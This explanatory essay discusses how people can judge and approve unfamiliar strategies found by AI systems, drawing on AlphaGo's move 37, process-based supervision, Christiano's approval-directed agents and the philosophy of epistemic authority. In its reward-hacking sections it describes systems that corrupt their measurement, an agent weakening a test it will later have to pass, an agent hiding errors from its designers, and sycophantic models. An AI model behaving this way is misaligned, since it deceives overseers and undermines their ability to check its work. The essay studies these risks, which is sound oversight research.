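# Human approval of unfamiliar or superhuman strategies found by AI systems

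## Move 37 and the problem of approving an unfamiliar method

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London research company DeepMind to play the board game Go, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. Professionals thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but later came to admire it. "Move 37" is now a common name for any effective method that an AI system finds and that people would not have considered. Some AI safety researchers want to reward AI systems only for methods that people endorse. Such unfamiliar methods are a problem for this approach, because it is not obvious what an endorsement is worth while nobody understands the method.

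### The move and its reception

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent surrounds and captures it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to enclose in the corners and along the sides, where the edge of the board forms part of the boundary, so players think in terms of lines, counting inwards from the edge. A stone on the third line mainly secures territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth gives up some of that security for influence over the centre.

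Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Players learn young that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. There, the move seemed to give Lee the territory it should have limited, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retelling for Go players. The move's value became clear only gradually, as the stone came to connect distant parts of the board and support several weak groups at once.

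*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including two from the AlphaGo team. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalled that players suspected the human operator had misplaced the stone at move 37. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the program well, was explaining the games to the staff. Baker stopped short at the move and tried to work out a reason for it. The room spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan, because the people who had built the program could explain the move little better than the public could.

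Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was at the match. He found the move odd, then beautiful. "It's not a human move," he said. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that at the press conference that evening he described himself as "quite speechless" and said he had never felt he was leading. In a statement on Google DeepMind's website, Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind and he now thought that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

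Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said after the game that the professional commentators had kept changing their minds about who was ahead, while AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances rose through the second half. Even after AlphaGo won, experts did not agree that move 37, the shoulder hit, had produced the win. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, whose comments appear in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time.

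Commentators still disagree about whether move 37 decided the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Ken Regan, in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, holds that the move did not win the game, and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. He thinks the damage was largely psychological. Modern engines, programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, provide some evidence, since the best are far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the engine KataGo would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. A more recent KataGo network gives the move about a quarter of its probability before doing any search. But KataGo's evaluation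 of the game hardly changes over move 37 and the moves just after it, and it doesn't rate Lee's reply as a mistake. So the move was very good but probably did not win the game, and it is famous because it was so far from what experts expected.

### How AlphaGo came to play it

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The version that played Lee had the same main parts but had trained for some months longer.

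AlphaGo's policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. Its probabilities therefore estimate how likely a human expert is to play each move.

The team then improved a copy of this network through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. The copy received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. It went on to beat the purely imitative network in more than 80% of their games. The team trained the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on one position from each game in a new set of self-play games. Its estimates are based on the results of games between programs, not directly on what a human master would think of a move.

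Search joins the two networks. For each possible move *a* in a position *s*, AlphaGo keeps three numbers: the prior probability *P*(*s*,*a*) from the policy network, a count *N*(*s*,*a*) of how often the search has tried the move, and an average *Q*(*s*,*a*) of how good the resulting positions looked. It judges those positions partly by the value network and partly by rollouts, very fast and crude games played to the end. At each step the search follows the move with the largest value of

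*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *u*(*s*,*a*), where *u*(*s*,*a*) is proportional to *P*(*s*,*a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*,*a*)).

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most. The term *u* is a bonus for moves a human would consider, and it shrinks each time the search visits the move. If one move has a prior of 30% and another has a prior of one in ten thousand, the first needs about 3,000 visits before its bonus falls to that of the second with no visits. That is a heavy handicap, but a program that examined 10,000 positions a second, by Hassabis's figure, could overcome it. Once the search visits the unlikely move, its action value, *Q*, can outweigh its low prior. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that move 37 must have had a very high action value to overcome so low a prior. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, also said in the University of Toronto's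 *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences guide the search at the start, and that the program can override them if it finds moves with better outcomes.

Google estimated the chance that a human player would choose move 37 at one in ten thousand. Retellings often garble this figure, which measures neither the chance of winning nor the quality of the move. The estimate is rough, since a network that fails to predict the expert's choice two times in five can hardly be exact about such rare events, but it is adequate as a measure of how unfamiliar the move was.

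### Game 4, when the strange moves were errors

Google gave the same figure, one in ten thousand, for a move that Lee played three days later. In game 4 AlphaGo was playing Black and had a large framework in the centre and a lead of perhaps ten points. Lee's 78th move, a stone in the middle of that framework, activated weaknesses that had looked harmless. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79. Hassabis explained on Twitter that the value network's output was still around 70% at that point and dropped only at about move 87. AlphaGo then made a series of peculiar moves that lost it points, and it resigned after move 180.

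AlphaGo's peculiar moves were mistakes, but people watching did not know what to make of them. Odd moves had turned out well all week, and some commentators wondered whether these would too. WFDD, an American public radio station, reported that the program had overestimated its chances because it had not properly interpreted Lee's move 78. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reported the next day that Redmond, the American professional who commentated on the match, had gone over the game again and become convinced that the celebrated move did not work. Today's engines support his conclusion; according to Go Magic, AlphaGo, playing Black, was still comfortably ahead after the move. Lee had found a move that this version of AlphaGo could not handle, although a correct reply would have refuted it.

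A stranger case came in Game 5, when AlphaGo, playing White, had a promising fight on the left side of the board and made an exchange that killed its own group. Fan Hui, who wrote the official commentary, wondered whether this was another critical blunder, but the program's data showed that its estimated win rate had barely moved. Fan explains in *Game 5* that the choice was foolish if one is looking for the best move, but that White was by no means behind on the whole board, and the dead stones turned out to be useful in a fight at the bottom a few moves later. AlphaGo won the game.

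Experts' surprise would not have helped an observer tell good unfamiliar moves from bad ones before the games ended, because experts were surprised every time. The one-in-ten-thousand figure would not have helped either, because it applied equally to a move that modern engines rate as good and to one that they refute.

AlphaGo's running estimate of its own chances was more useful. It rose in game 2 and collapsed around move 87 of game 4, and anyone who saw the collapse had good reason to read the moves after it as errors. AlphaGo's training made such errors likely because its reward counted only a win or a loss, not the margin. Once every continuation looks lost, giving away points on a long shot carries no penalty. But the critical move was 79, when the estimate was still high. The estimate came from the same faulty evaluation of the position that produced the move, so it was least reliable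 when somebody needed it. Regan raised a similar worry about game 2, where AlphaGo's assessment of who was leading differed from the human commentators' and only AlphaGo was available to settle the matter.

People could also analyse moves by hand. Redmond spent a night and part of the next day analysing the position in game 4, with the DeepMind team to talk to. He succeeded because the position was a tactical fight, in which an analyst can follow sequences of forced replies to the end and see who survives. Move 37 offers very little of that kind to check. Its merit depends on how one values the shapes it leads to over the next fifty or a hundred moves, and AlphaGo had become better than people at judging that.

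A separately trained program of equal strength would have been the best way to check move 37, but none existed in March 2016. The programmers could not check it themselves because, by their own account, they did not play Go well enough to probe AlphaGo's weaknesses. Whoever supervises the first system to surpass human level at some task can expect the same problem.

### Supervising outcomes and supervising methods

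In Go, people can wait to see whether an unfamiliar move leads to a win, and the worst a bad move can do is lose the game. Safety researchers are concerned with tasks where the harm might be large or the result hard to interpret, so they want someone to judge the method itself. That person or group, perhaps helped by other AI systems, is called the overseer. Approval here means the overseer's judgement that a method is acceptable to use, which is separate from whether the method works.

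*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun for Ought, a research organisation that was building AI tools for reasoning, places machine-learning systems on a spectrum between two kinds of supervision. Outcome-based supervision rewards good final results, however the system reached them, while process-based supervision rewards steps or methods that an overseer judges good. AlphaGo's self-play is close to purely outcome-based, because the only feedback is a single number at the end of each game. The essay uses the example of MuZero, a later DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi. One of MuZero's components looks like a model of the world, because it predicts the next state from the present state and an action. But training adjusts all the components together to earn the most reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way a person could recognise.

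The process end of the spectrum is more familiar from ordinary engineering. Astronomers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to judge by, but they expected it to work because they understood its deployment plan and its modules. Most real systems would fall between the two ends. An AI adviser for business decisions, another of the essay's examples, could learn from returns and come to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. It could also learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with good tools for examining them.

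Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for preferring to supervise process rather than outcomes. First, many important tasks, such as making thirty-year forecasts, setting policy and doing theoretical research, have no outcome to learn from, or the outcome comes too late. The second reason is safety. Nobody can write down a long-term objective that excludes every side effect people would dislike if they understood it, so designers use a substitute that does not fully separate things that seem good from things that are good. A sufficiently capable system under pressure to raise the measured result will eventually corrupt the measurement if that is easier. Designers can avoid relying on the measurement if people understand the role of every component and have reason to think it fills that role.

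Human approval of a method can matter even when its result scores well, because the measure used to score it may be unsound. Approval adds little when the measure is sound, but an unsound measure can give a high score to a bad outcome. Approval of the method is meant to provide evidence that doesn't depend on that measure.

The essay acknowledges that training end to end on any single metric can almost always improve that metric, and that systems trained on outcomes beat structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Go is another example. If AlphaGo's designers had rewarded only moves that a panel of professionals approved in advance, they would have built a safer system that imitated professional play, but it would not have played move 37.

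### Two readings of a strategy nobody understands

The danger is known as reward hacking, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. The reward may be badly specified. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and learns to push things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. A bug or missing rule in the environment can also let the system skip the task. Having people give the reward themselves does not prevent reward hacking, because their ratings are also an imperfect measure. Language models that learn from human ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they would like to hear.

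A hack can also extend over several actions. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step when at least two of its steps were needed together and neither would have been enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test it will later have to pass. Each step may look innocent on its own, and the early steps can spoil the evidence the overseer will use to judge the later ones. Longer tasks create more opportunities for such hacks and lead systems into situations that people know less well.

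Farquhar and colleagues use move 37 to argue that a system trained on outcomes will not keep to strategies that human experts can understand. They say that a strategy experts don't understand may be a good one that people had never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because it has reached unfamiliar territory where the reward no longer measures what its designers meant. They add that one cannot in general count on people to tell which it is, or even to notice that there is something to decide. Go players did notice move 37, but it violated centuries of shared doctrine. In a field with less doctrine, an unprecedented strategy might not look odd to anyone.

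In Go, a strange strategy can't be exploiting a flaw in the reward, because the rules define winning exactly and the system is rewarded only for winning. A strategy that keeps winning is a good one, however bizarre it looks. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the quality of move 37 to this exactness. Few tasks have such an exact definition of success. In the computer game StarCraft, winning is still fairly well defined, but people tacitly assume limits, such as how many actions a player can take per minute. For a conversation or open-ended work on a computer, it is hard to write any reward that matches what people want. The mismatch does more harm as training improves, because a better optimiser finds more of the places where the reward differs from what people intended.

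AlphaGo misjudged the position at move 79 of Game 4, so that move was neither a brilliant discovery nor an exploit of a flaw in the reward, which was as exact as in any other game. An overseer who faces an unfamiliar method must therefore consider whether it is a discovery, an exploit or a mistake. Mistakes are the easiest to deal with because they tend to show up in the result, as this one did when Lee won. A true discovery and a successful exploit both predict a high score, so no number of high scores of the same kind can show which one the overseer is facing. The evidence to distinguish them has to come from outside the reward. The usual proposal is to have a person examine the method and understand it, but that understanding is scarce when the method is unfamiliar.

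The overseer can refuse to approve strategies that nobody understands, which blocks harmful ones but also excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues openly accept this drawback in their own training method, which rewards only plans whose merit an overseer can foresee, and they say that no overseer could have predicted how advantageous move 37 would be. How much refusal loses depends on the task. In Go, it would have lost nearly all of AlphaGo's advantage over people and, with it, the new openings that professionals have since taken up. In a task where one undetected exploit could do lasting damage, refusal may be worth the loss.

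The overseer can also approve the method, but if the only reason is that it scored well, the approval adds no information beyond the reward, and a flaw in the reward goes undetected. The commentators in Seoul who came round to move 37 after AlphaGo had won had weaker grounds than they may have felt, and their judgement held up because the rules of Go define winning exactly. People have proposed three solutions: refusing methods whose merit nobody can foresee, trusting a system on its record of results, and having an AI explain the method until people can judge it for themselves.

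## Approval from understanding and approval from trust in the system

An overseer can approve a method because she understands why it works and when it would fail (understanding-based approval), or because she trusts its source without understanding the method itself (deference-based approval). Philosophers have long studied the same contrast, asking what a person gains by understanding something instead of taking it on someone's word, and when taking someone's word is rational.

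Suppose a chess coach is preparing a student for a tournament, and her engine recommends sacrificing a pawn early in the game. The opponent has not yet castled, so their king is still in the middle of the back row instead of sheltered behind pawns near the corner. Capturing the pawn would cost the opponent time and open the column in front of the king, where a rook could attack the king. The coach might approve the sacrifice because she sees this plan, or because the engine is far stronger than any human player and she has never known it to be wrong, and her student plays the same move either way.

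### What understanding adds to knowing

Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* adapts a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A house burns down, and the fire chief tells the family's young son that faulty wiring caused the fire. Because the chief is a reliable source, the boy now knows that faulty wiring caused it. Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, since the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, another philosopher, gives a similar example about reasons. Someone might accept from a trusted authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, but might not know what to say if asked about eating fish or animals that farmers keep in better conditions.

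Grimm replies that a person can know a cause in two ways. One is to assent to a sentence of the form "this happened because of that". The other is to grasp how a change in one thing would change the other, which Grimm thinks is understanding. He compares the first to accepting from a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and even that this is necessarily so, without seeing that the sum could not come out differently. On this view, the boy has a little understanding if he sees that sound wiring would have saved the house, and the fire chief has much more. Likewise, a cook who blames the onions for her watering eyes understands something, but a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also say which other vegetables would have the same effect. Understanding therefore comes in degrees, and a person understands more if they can answer more questions of the form "what if things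 had been different?"

Other philosophers also describe understanding in terms of abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Catherine Elgin holds that people who grasp how things connect can apply what they know to new cases and draw new inferences from it. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for the ability to work with the relation between a claim and its reason, for example by drawing the right conclusions from it. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that these abilities are not special, because ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. An overseer can test for these abilities without settling that dispute, since neither side denies that people who understand have them.

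Testing is necessary because feeling that you understand something is weak evidence that you do. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. A coach who says she sees the point of the sacrifice may be just as wrong.

The player can show that she understands the pawn sacrifice by answering four kinds of question with the engine switched off. She should be able to predict the next step, which is to bring a rook to the open file. She should recognize how a different position would change the plan; for instance, the sacrifice loses its point if the opponent has already castled. She should be able to explain why the alternatives are worse, such as a quiet developing move that would keep the pawn but give the opponent time to castle. She should also know when the sacrifice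 would fail. If the players exchange queens, the attack loses most of its force and the missing pawn begins to matter.

A coach could memorise the answers for one position, so the questions have to concern positions she has not studied. A test on new cases, taken without help, is called a transfer test. Prediction is the weakest of the four abilities as evidence for approval, because a coach could learn the engine's habits and predict its mistakes as well as its good moves. Knowing when the method would fail is stronger evidence, since she can check her answer by playing the position out.

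None of these abilities requires the coach to follow every detail. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, argue that to understand a mathematical proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. Their earlier *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs* (2019) cites the related view that understanding keeps a reader from getting lost in details. A reader who checks each line of a proof without knowing why its author took those steps would notice a slip in a calculation. A reader who sees the plan without having checked each line would instead notice someone applying the argument where it doesn't work. The coach is like the second reader, because she grasps the principle of the sacrifice but cannot calculate every variation the engine has examined.

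Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another this kind of understanding just by telling them something. Myles Burnyeat thought that expressing understanding does not normally impart it to the listener, whereas expressing knowledge often does. A latecomer who says "traffic" is an easy counterexample, since everyone then understands why he is late, but his listeners already know how traffic delays people. A listener without that background would not understand the explanation, and if she accepted it, she would do so out of trust.

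### When an authority's judgement replaces one's own

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski has given the best-known defence of such trust. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014) summarises her theory, which she modelled on Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Its central claim, the preemption thesis, is that an authority's belief gives me a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" rather than being added to them. *Epistemic Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which she developed the theory, lists the further condition of content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite.

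For Zagzebski, people should treat someone as an authority only if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by adopting that authority's beliefs than by working it out themselves. This is not blind obedience, because they still have to decide whom to trust. A satellite navigation system can be an authority, according to Zagzebski, so a chess engine would easily qualify too.

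Zagzebski's main argument concerns track records. If I always follow a better judge, my error rate falls to theirs, but if I overrule them whenever my own reasons seem strong, I bring back some of my own mistakes. The philosopher Arnon Keren objects that a believer can also suspend judgement instead of agreeing or disagreeing, and that doing so in some disputed cases at least avoids falsehood. Zagzebski answers that the authority can also declare a question open, so I would still do best to follow them. She grants that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding truth might reasonably suspend judgement more often.

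The track-record argument is right about which move to choose, but it leaves out what the coach can learn from disagreeing with the engine. Suppose half of all proposed pawn sacrifices are sound, the engine judges 99% of them correctly and the coach 70%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the engine is right about 42 times for every time it is wrong, so the coach should choose the engine's move, as Zagzebski says. But the engine errs in 2.3% of cases when they disagree and only 0.4% when they agree. The coach's own opinion should not change the move, but it lets her identify positions where an engine error is about five times as likely. She loses that information if she replaces her reasons with the engine's verdict.

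Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports that Katherine Dormandy makes a similar point in terms of probability. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes *p*, and *r* a separate reason of one's own for *p*. Then *p* is more probable given both *a* and *r* than given *a* alone. Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has usually considered *r* already, so a layperson who adds it counts it twice. The reply succeeds when the authority has in fact considered *r*, because *r* raises the probability of *p* only if it still bears on *p* once one knows the authority's opinion. Often a layperson cannot tell whether it does. The philosopher Józef Bocheński recalled that as a trainee pilot he had carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet by one route. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called the plan nonsense and ordered 5,500 feet and a different route, without giving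 a reason. Bocheński complied without knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his original plan.

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption, which means letting an authority's reasons replace our own, gives people no way out of a corrupt community. Someone who grows up among extremists will conscientiously choose extremist authorities, then set aside the reasons that might have corrected the choice. Jäger answers that such people are not real authorities, because a real authority has to be in a better position to know, but he concedes that this doesn't help anyone who has picked the wrong one. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey concludes that we should not preempt as a general policy. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption that lets laypeople rationally disagree with an authority in a limited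 range of cases.

Jäger's own objection concerns understanding. Good teachers usually want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than drop those reasons and adopt the teacher's conclusion. A pupil cannot see this after putting all of those reasons aside. A coach who wants to learn from her engine is in the same position.

### Trusting a process that nobody can survey

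The case for deference looks stronger when no person could check the work. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know every element of it that bears on whether the result is right. It is essentially opaque if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. Durán contrasts large computations, in which nobody can examine and justify every element, with mathematical proofs, which mathematicians can survey and often do. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, also counts a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision can't inspect its steps soon enough to use them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from human limitations at all, which would mean that better training could not remove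 all of it.

A person can understand and approve a method even if the process that found it is opaque, because an opaque process can produce a method with a simple principle. The coach can never review the millions of positions that the engine searched, but she doesn't need to, because she is approving only the sacrifice. Understanding-based approval is hardest when the method is opaque too, and no summary of it would let a person answer questions about changed cases.

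*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) proposes computational reliabilism as a way to justify belief in the results of opaque processes. On this view, which was developed for computer simulations, a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time. The paper names four sources of evidence for reliability: checks that the code solves its equations correctly and that its output matches the world; checks that the result survives changes to the model; the history of successes and failures with similar methods; and the knowledge of experts who build and use the simulation. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the view to algorithms generally and calls it externalist, because the justification does not depend on displaying the algorithm's inner workings.

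Humphreys objected to reliabilism on the ground that a process can be right nearly always and still make rare errors too grave to tolerate. Suppose a police face-recognition program picks out the right suspect in almost every case but once identifies an innocent person. In his view, that single error is reason to stop calling the program reliable, however little it changes the average. Durán defends reliabilism against the objection. It still raises a problem for anyone who approves methods by their source, because a success rate counts all errors equally and an overseer may care mostly about the worst.

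Another difficulty is that a process can be reliable without anyone having good reason to think so. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that when errors have serious moral or legal consequences, people who act on a computed result can't just assume it is correct. They have to assess the system, and most of the evidence Durán and Formanek list comes from specialists who understand at least part of it. Under computational reliabilism, the user therefore doesn't need to understand the process, but other people need to understand the code, the model or the subject.

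### Whether deference adds an independent check

Some people would say that only understanding-based approval means anything. Their best argument is that an overseer who defers adds no independent check. Write *R* for the system's recommendation of a method, *G* for the method's being good and *A* for the overseer's approval. If she approves whatever the system recommends, then *A* is certain once *R* has happened, whether the method is good or bad, and so

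Pr(*G* | *R*, *A*) = Pr(*G* | *R*).

When an overseer approves a method only because she trusts the system that recommended it, her approval adds no evidence that the method is good beyond the recommendation itself. She would have approved the opposite method just as readily if the system had recommended it. Adding overseers who all defer to the same system doesn't help, because a hundred such approvals contain no more information than one. An overseer who understands the methods she reviews would have refused some of the bad ones, so her approval is evidence that the method is good.

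People reasonably defer to doctors and engineers every day. A patient who takes a prescribed drug usually has no idea how it works. Her consent is not evidence about the drug, but other people have tested it, and a pharmacist or a second doctor may notice a wrong dose. She can also catch some errors herself. Thomas Grundmann points out that laypeople can notice when other authorities disagree with an expert, when the expert contradicts herself, or when a claim has consequences that another field shows to be false. In an example of Zagzebski's, a patient whose doctor suddenly prescribes 4,000 pills a day should stop treating that doctor as an authority.

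Approval can be meaningful even when it isn't based on understanding. A person's deference can be informative about the source she trusts, provided that she would have withdrawn her trust from a bad one. It adds nothing about a particular method unless she keeps some test that the method could fail. That matters less in medicine and engineering, because some people in the institution can judge the particular drug or bridge and would lose something by being wrong. But institutions can also fail at this. C. A. J. Coady observed that the people with power in an institution may not be its wisest members, and Zagzebski agrees that if those in power also lead the institution's reflection on itself, they will be biased towards keeping their position. She thinks a community has to listen to outside critics and to dissent from within.

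A patient can safely defer to a doctor about a drug because the doctor trusts researchers who have examined it. When an AI system uses a method unfamiliar to every expert, as with move 37, the chain of trust can end at the system itself. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, sees this problem in research. The standard account of why scientists may rely on one another's results is based on networks of trust among people. Opaque AI applications now do some of the work in those networks, and the account does not explain how to trust them.

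### The pawn sacrifice when the engine has a flaw

The coach's two grounds for approval lead to different decisions if the engine has a flaw. Suppose it overrates attacks along an open file and recommends the same pawn sacrifice in positions where the opponent can castle on the next move. If she approves because she believes the engine is never wrong, she accepts both the good sacrifice and the bad ones until her students have lost enough games to make her doubt it. If she approves because she understands the plan, she keeps the first sacrifice and rejects the others, since the king will not stay in the middle long enough for the attack to work.

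Now suppose the engine's makers announce the flaw. The coach who relied on the engine has to withdraw her approval from every sacrifice the flaw might have affected, including the sound one, because she has no other reason to believe in it. The coach who understands the sound sacrifice can still approve of it. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that a person who has grasped how a car engine works still understands it after hearing that her informant was unreliable, and the same holds for a coach who has grasped a plan.

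Both coaches might miss another flaw. The opponent may have a defence that begins by returning the pawn and works only because of a precise sequence twelve moves long. The coach who understands the plan has the right principle, but she approves a sacrifice that fails on a detail she never calculated. She may also have learned what such attacks are worth by studying this engine's games. Her errors would then no longer be independent of the engine's, and she might overrate the same attacks while answering every question about the plan fluently. A second engine with different training would be more likely to find either mistake.

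Relying on her own understanding can also lead the coach to reject sound moves. A pawn sacrifice may bring a benefit only thirty moves later, through small advantages that she can't connect to the missing pawn. If she vetoes every recommendation she disagrees with, then on the figures above she rejects about 42 sound sacrifices for each unsound one. In a chess game she would do better to investigate when she disagrees, by playing the line out or consulting the second engine, and to follow the recommendation if she finds nothing wrong.

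## What people approve now and what they would approve if they understood

A coach may judge a sacrifice differently after playing it out than she would at first sight, so her approval depends on when someone asks her. A Go professional, for example, might judge AlphaGo's move 37 three times. When she first sees it, she calls it a mistake, as most professionals did. That evening she approves of it because she has seen AlphaGo win, though she can't say when such a move would fail. After several years of study with engines, she still approves and can explain why.

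Only the professional's first answer was available when AlphaGo had to move. Her last answer is an example of idealized approval, the approval an overseer would give after more time, information or help. AlphaGo could not have played move 37 if it had needed her actual approval. Her idealized approval would have allowed the move, but somebody would have had to predict it in March 2016.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

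In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an AI system, Arthur, that chooses actions by predicting what a person, Hugh, would approve. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh usually doesn't rate actions himself, so he can oversee many such agents at once.

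If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Christiano expects Arthur to do lacklustre work, which Hugh would soon notice. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues a goal. If its designers get the goal slightly wrong, the agent has a reason to hide the error from them.

Christiano concedes that the design has a drawback. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decision. When Arthur plays chess, it should make moves that are actually good, not moves that Hugh thinks are good. But if Arthur is so much smarter than Hugh that it knows exactly what he will say, it does what Hugh would have told it to.

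Hugh can also make mistakes in how he rates actions. Suppose Arthur must either drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01. Arthur drives onto the bridge, because Hugh would give the same 0 for crossing a bridge that collapses as for taking a needless detour.

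Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can judge the action by what Arthur knew, rating crossing highly only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make his ratings reflect the stakes. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for a detour, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but now Arthur takes the detour. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, which is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why.

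This problem arises because Hugh knows more than Arthur, so giving the overseer more information can make the problem worse. An overseer with hindsight may approve of a reckless gamble because it succeeded. The Go professional has this hindsight on the evening of the game, when she knows who won.

### Giving the overseer more time and help

The Hugh whose ratings Arthur predicts can be much more capable than the real one. He can think about a decision for longer than would be practical and use powerful computers and many assistants. He can also judge smaller steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines to explore instead of its final move. Christiano argues that if he could think in depth about each of billions of such choices, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

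In Go, this would solve only part of the problem. Hugh could understand and approve AlphaGo's rule for dividing its search among moves, since it fits on one line. But AlphaGo also relied on its value network to judge positions. Hugh could not work out in a few hours whether the network was right about a position whose merits would emerge fifty moves later, so if he approved its judgement, he would be deferring to it.

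Christiano proposes strengthening the overseer and the agent together, in small steps. The agent, Arthur, could start by advising the overseer, Hugh, in real time, then help him define a better overseer, and eventually oversee a more powerful successor. For this to work, each overseer has to approve of the next and recognise whether it is an improvement.

Christiano prefers small steps partly because long reflection might change the judge. Someone who thought about a question for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. Christiano worries less about a few hours of thinking at a desk under normal conditions, because they are close to ordinary life and leave little time for strange lines of thought.

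A few hours of study would probably not have been enough to understand the shoulder hit at move 37. Michael Redmond needed until the next day to analyse even the more tractable fight in game 4. An expert who studies for years might understand the move, but her taste in moves would change along with her knowledge. That change could be the improvement people hope for from study, or it could mean that she has absorbed the engine's habits, including its mistakes.

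### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Philosophers had used idealized judges for decades before Christiano, mostly to explain what makes something right or good. Roderick Firth, for example, proposed that an action is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out moral knowledge because requiring the observer to know what is right would make the definition circular.

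Peter Railton applied a similar idea to what is good for one person. The simplest version holds that something is good for you if you would want it once you were fully informed. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a counterexample: someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows, so she doesn't want to look. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes Railton's solution, which imagines A+, a version of a person A with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it in A's actual situation, even if A+ doesn't want it for himself. Christiano's first repair to the bridge example is similar, because Hugh has to judge the crossing from Arthur's position.

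In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that this approach is unworkable. His first objection is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many fully informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. His other objections start from the claim that a person can judge some kinds of life only by living them, and that living one can make her unable to judge another fairly. An ideal advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. By then she might no longer appreciate each life as she did while living it, or the process might have driven her insane. She might also find ordinary life so poor by comparison that she thought her actual self would be better off dead.

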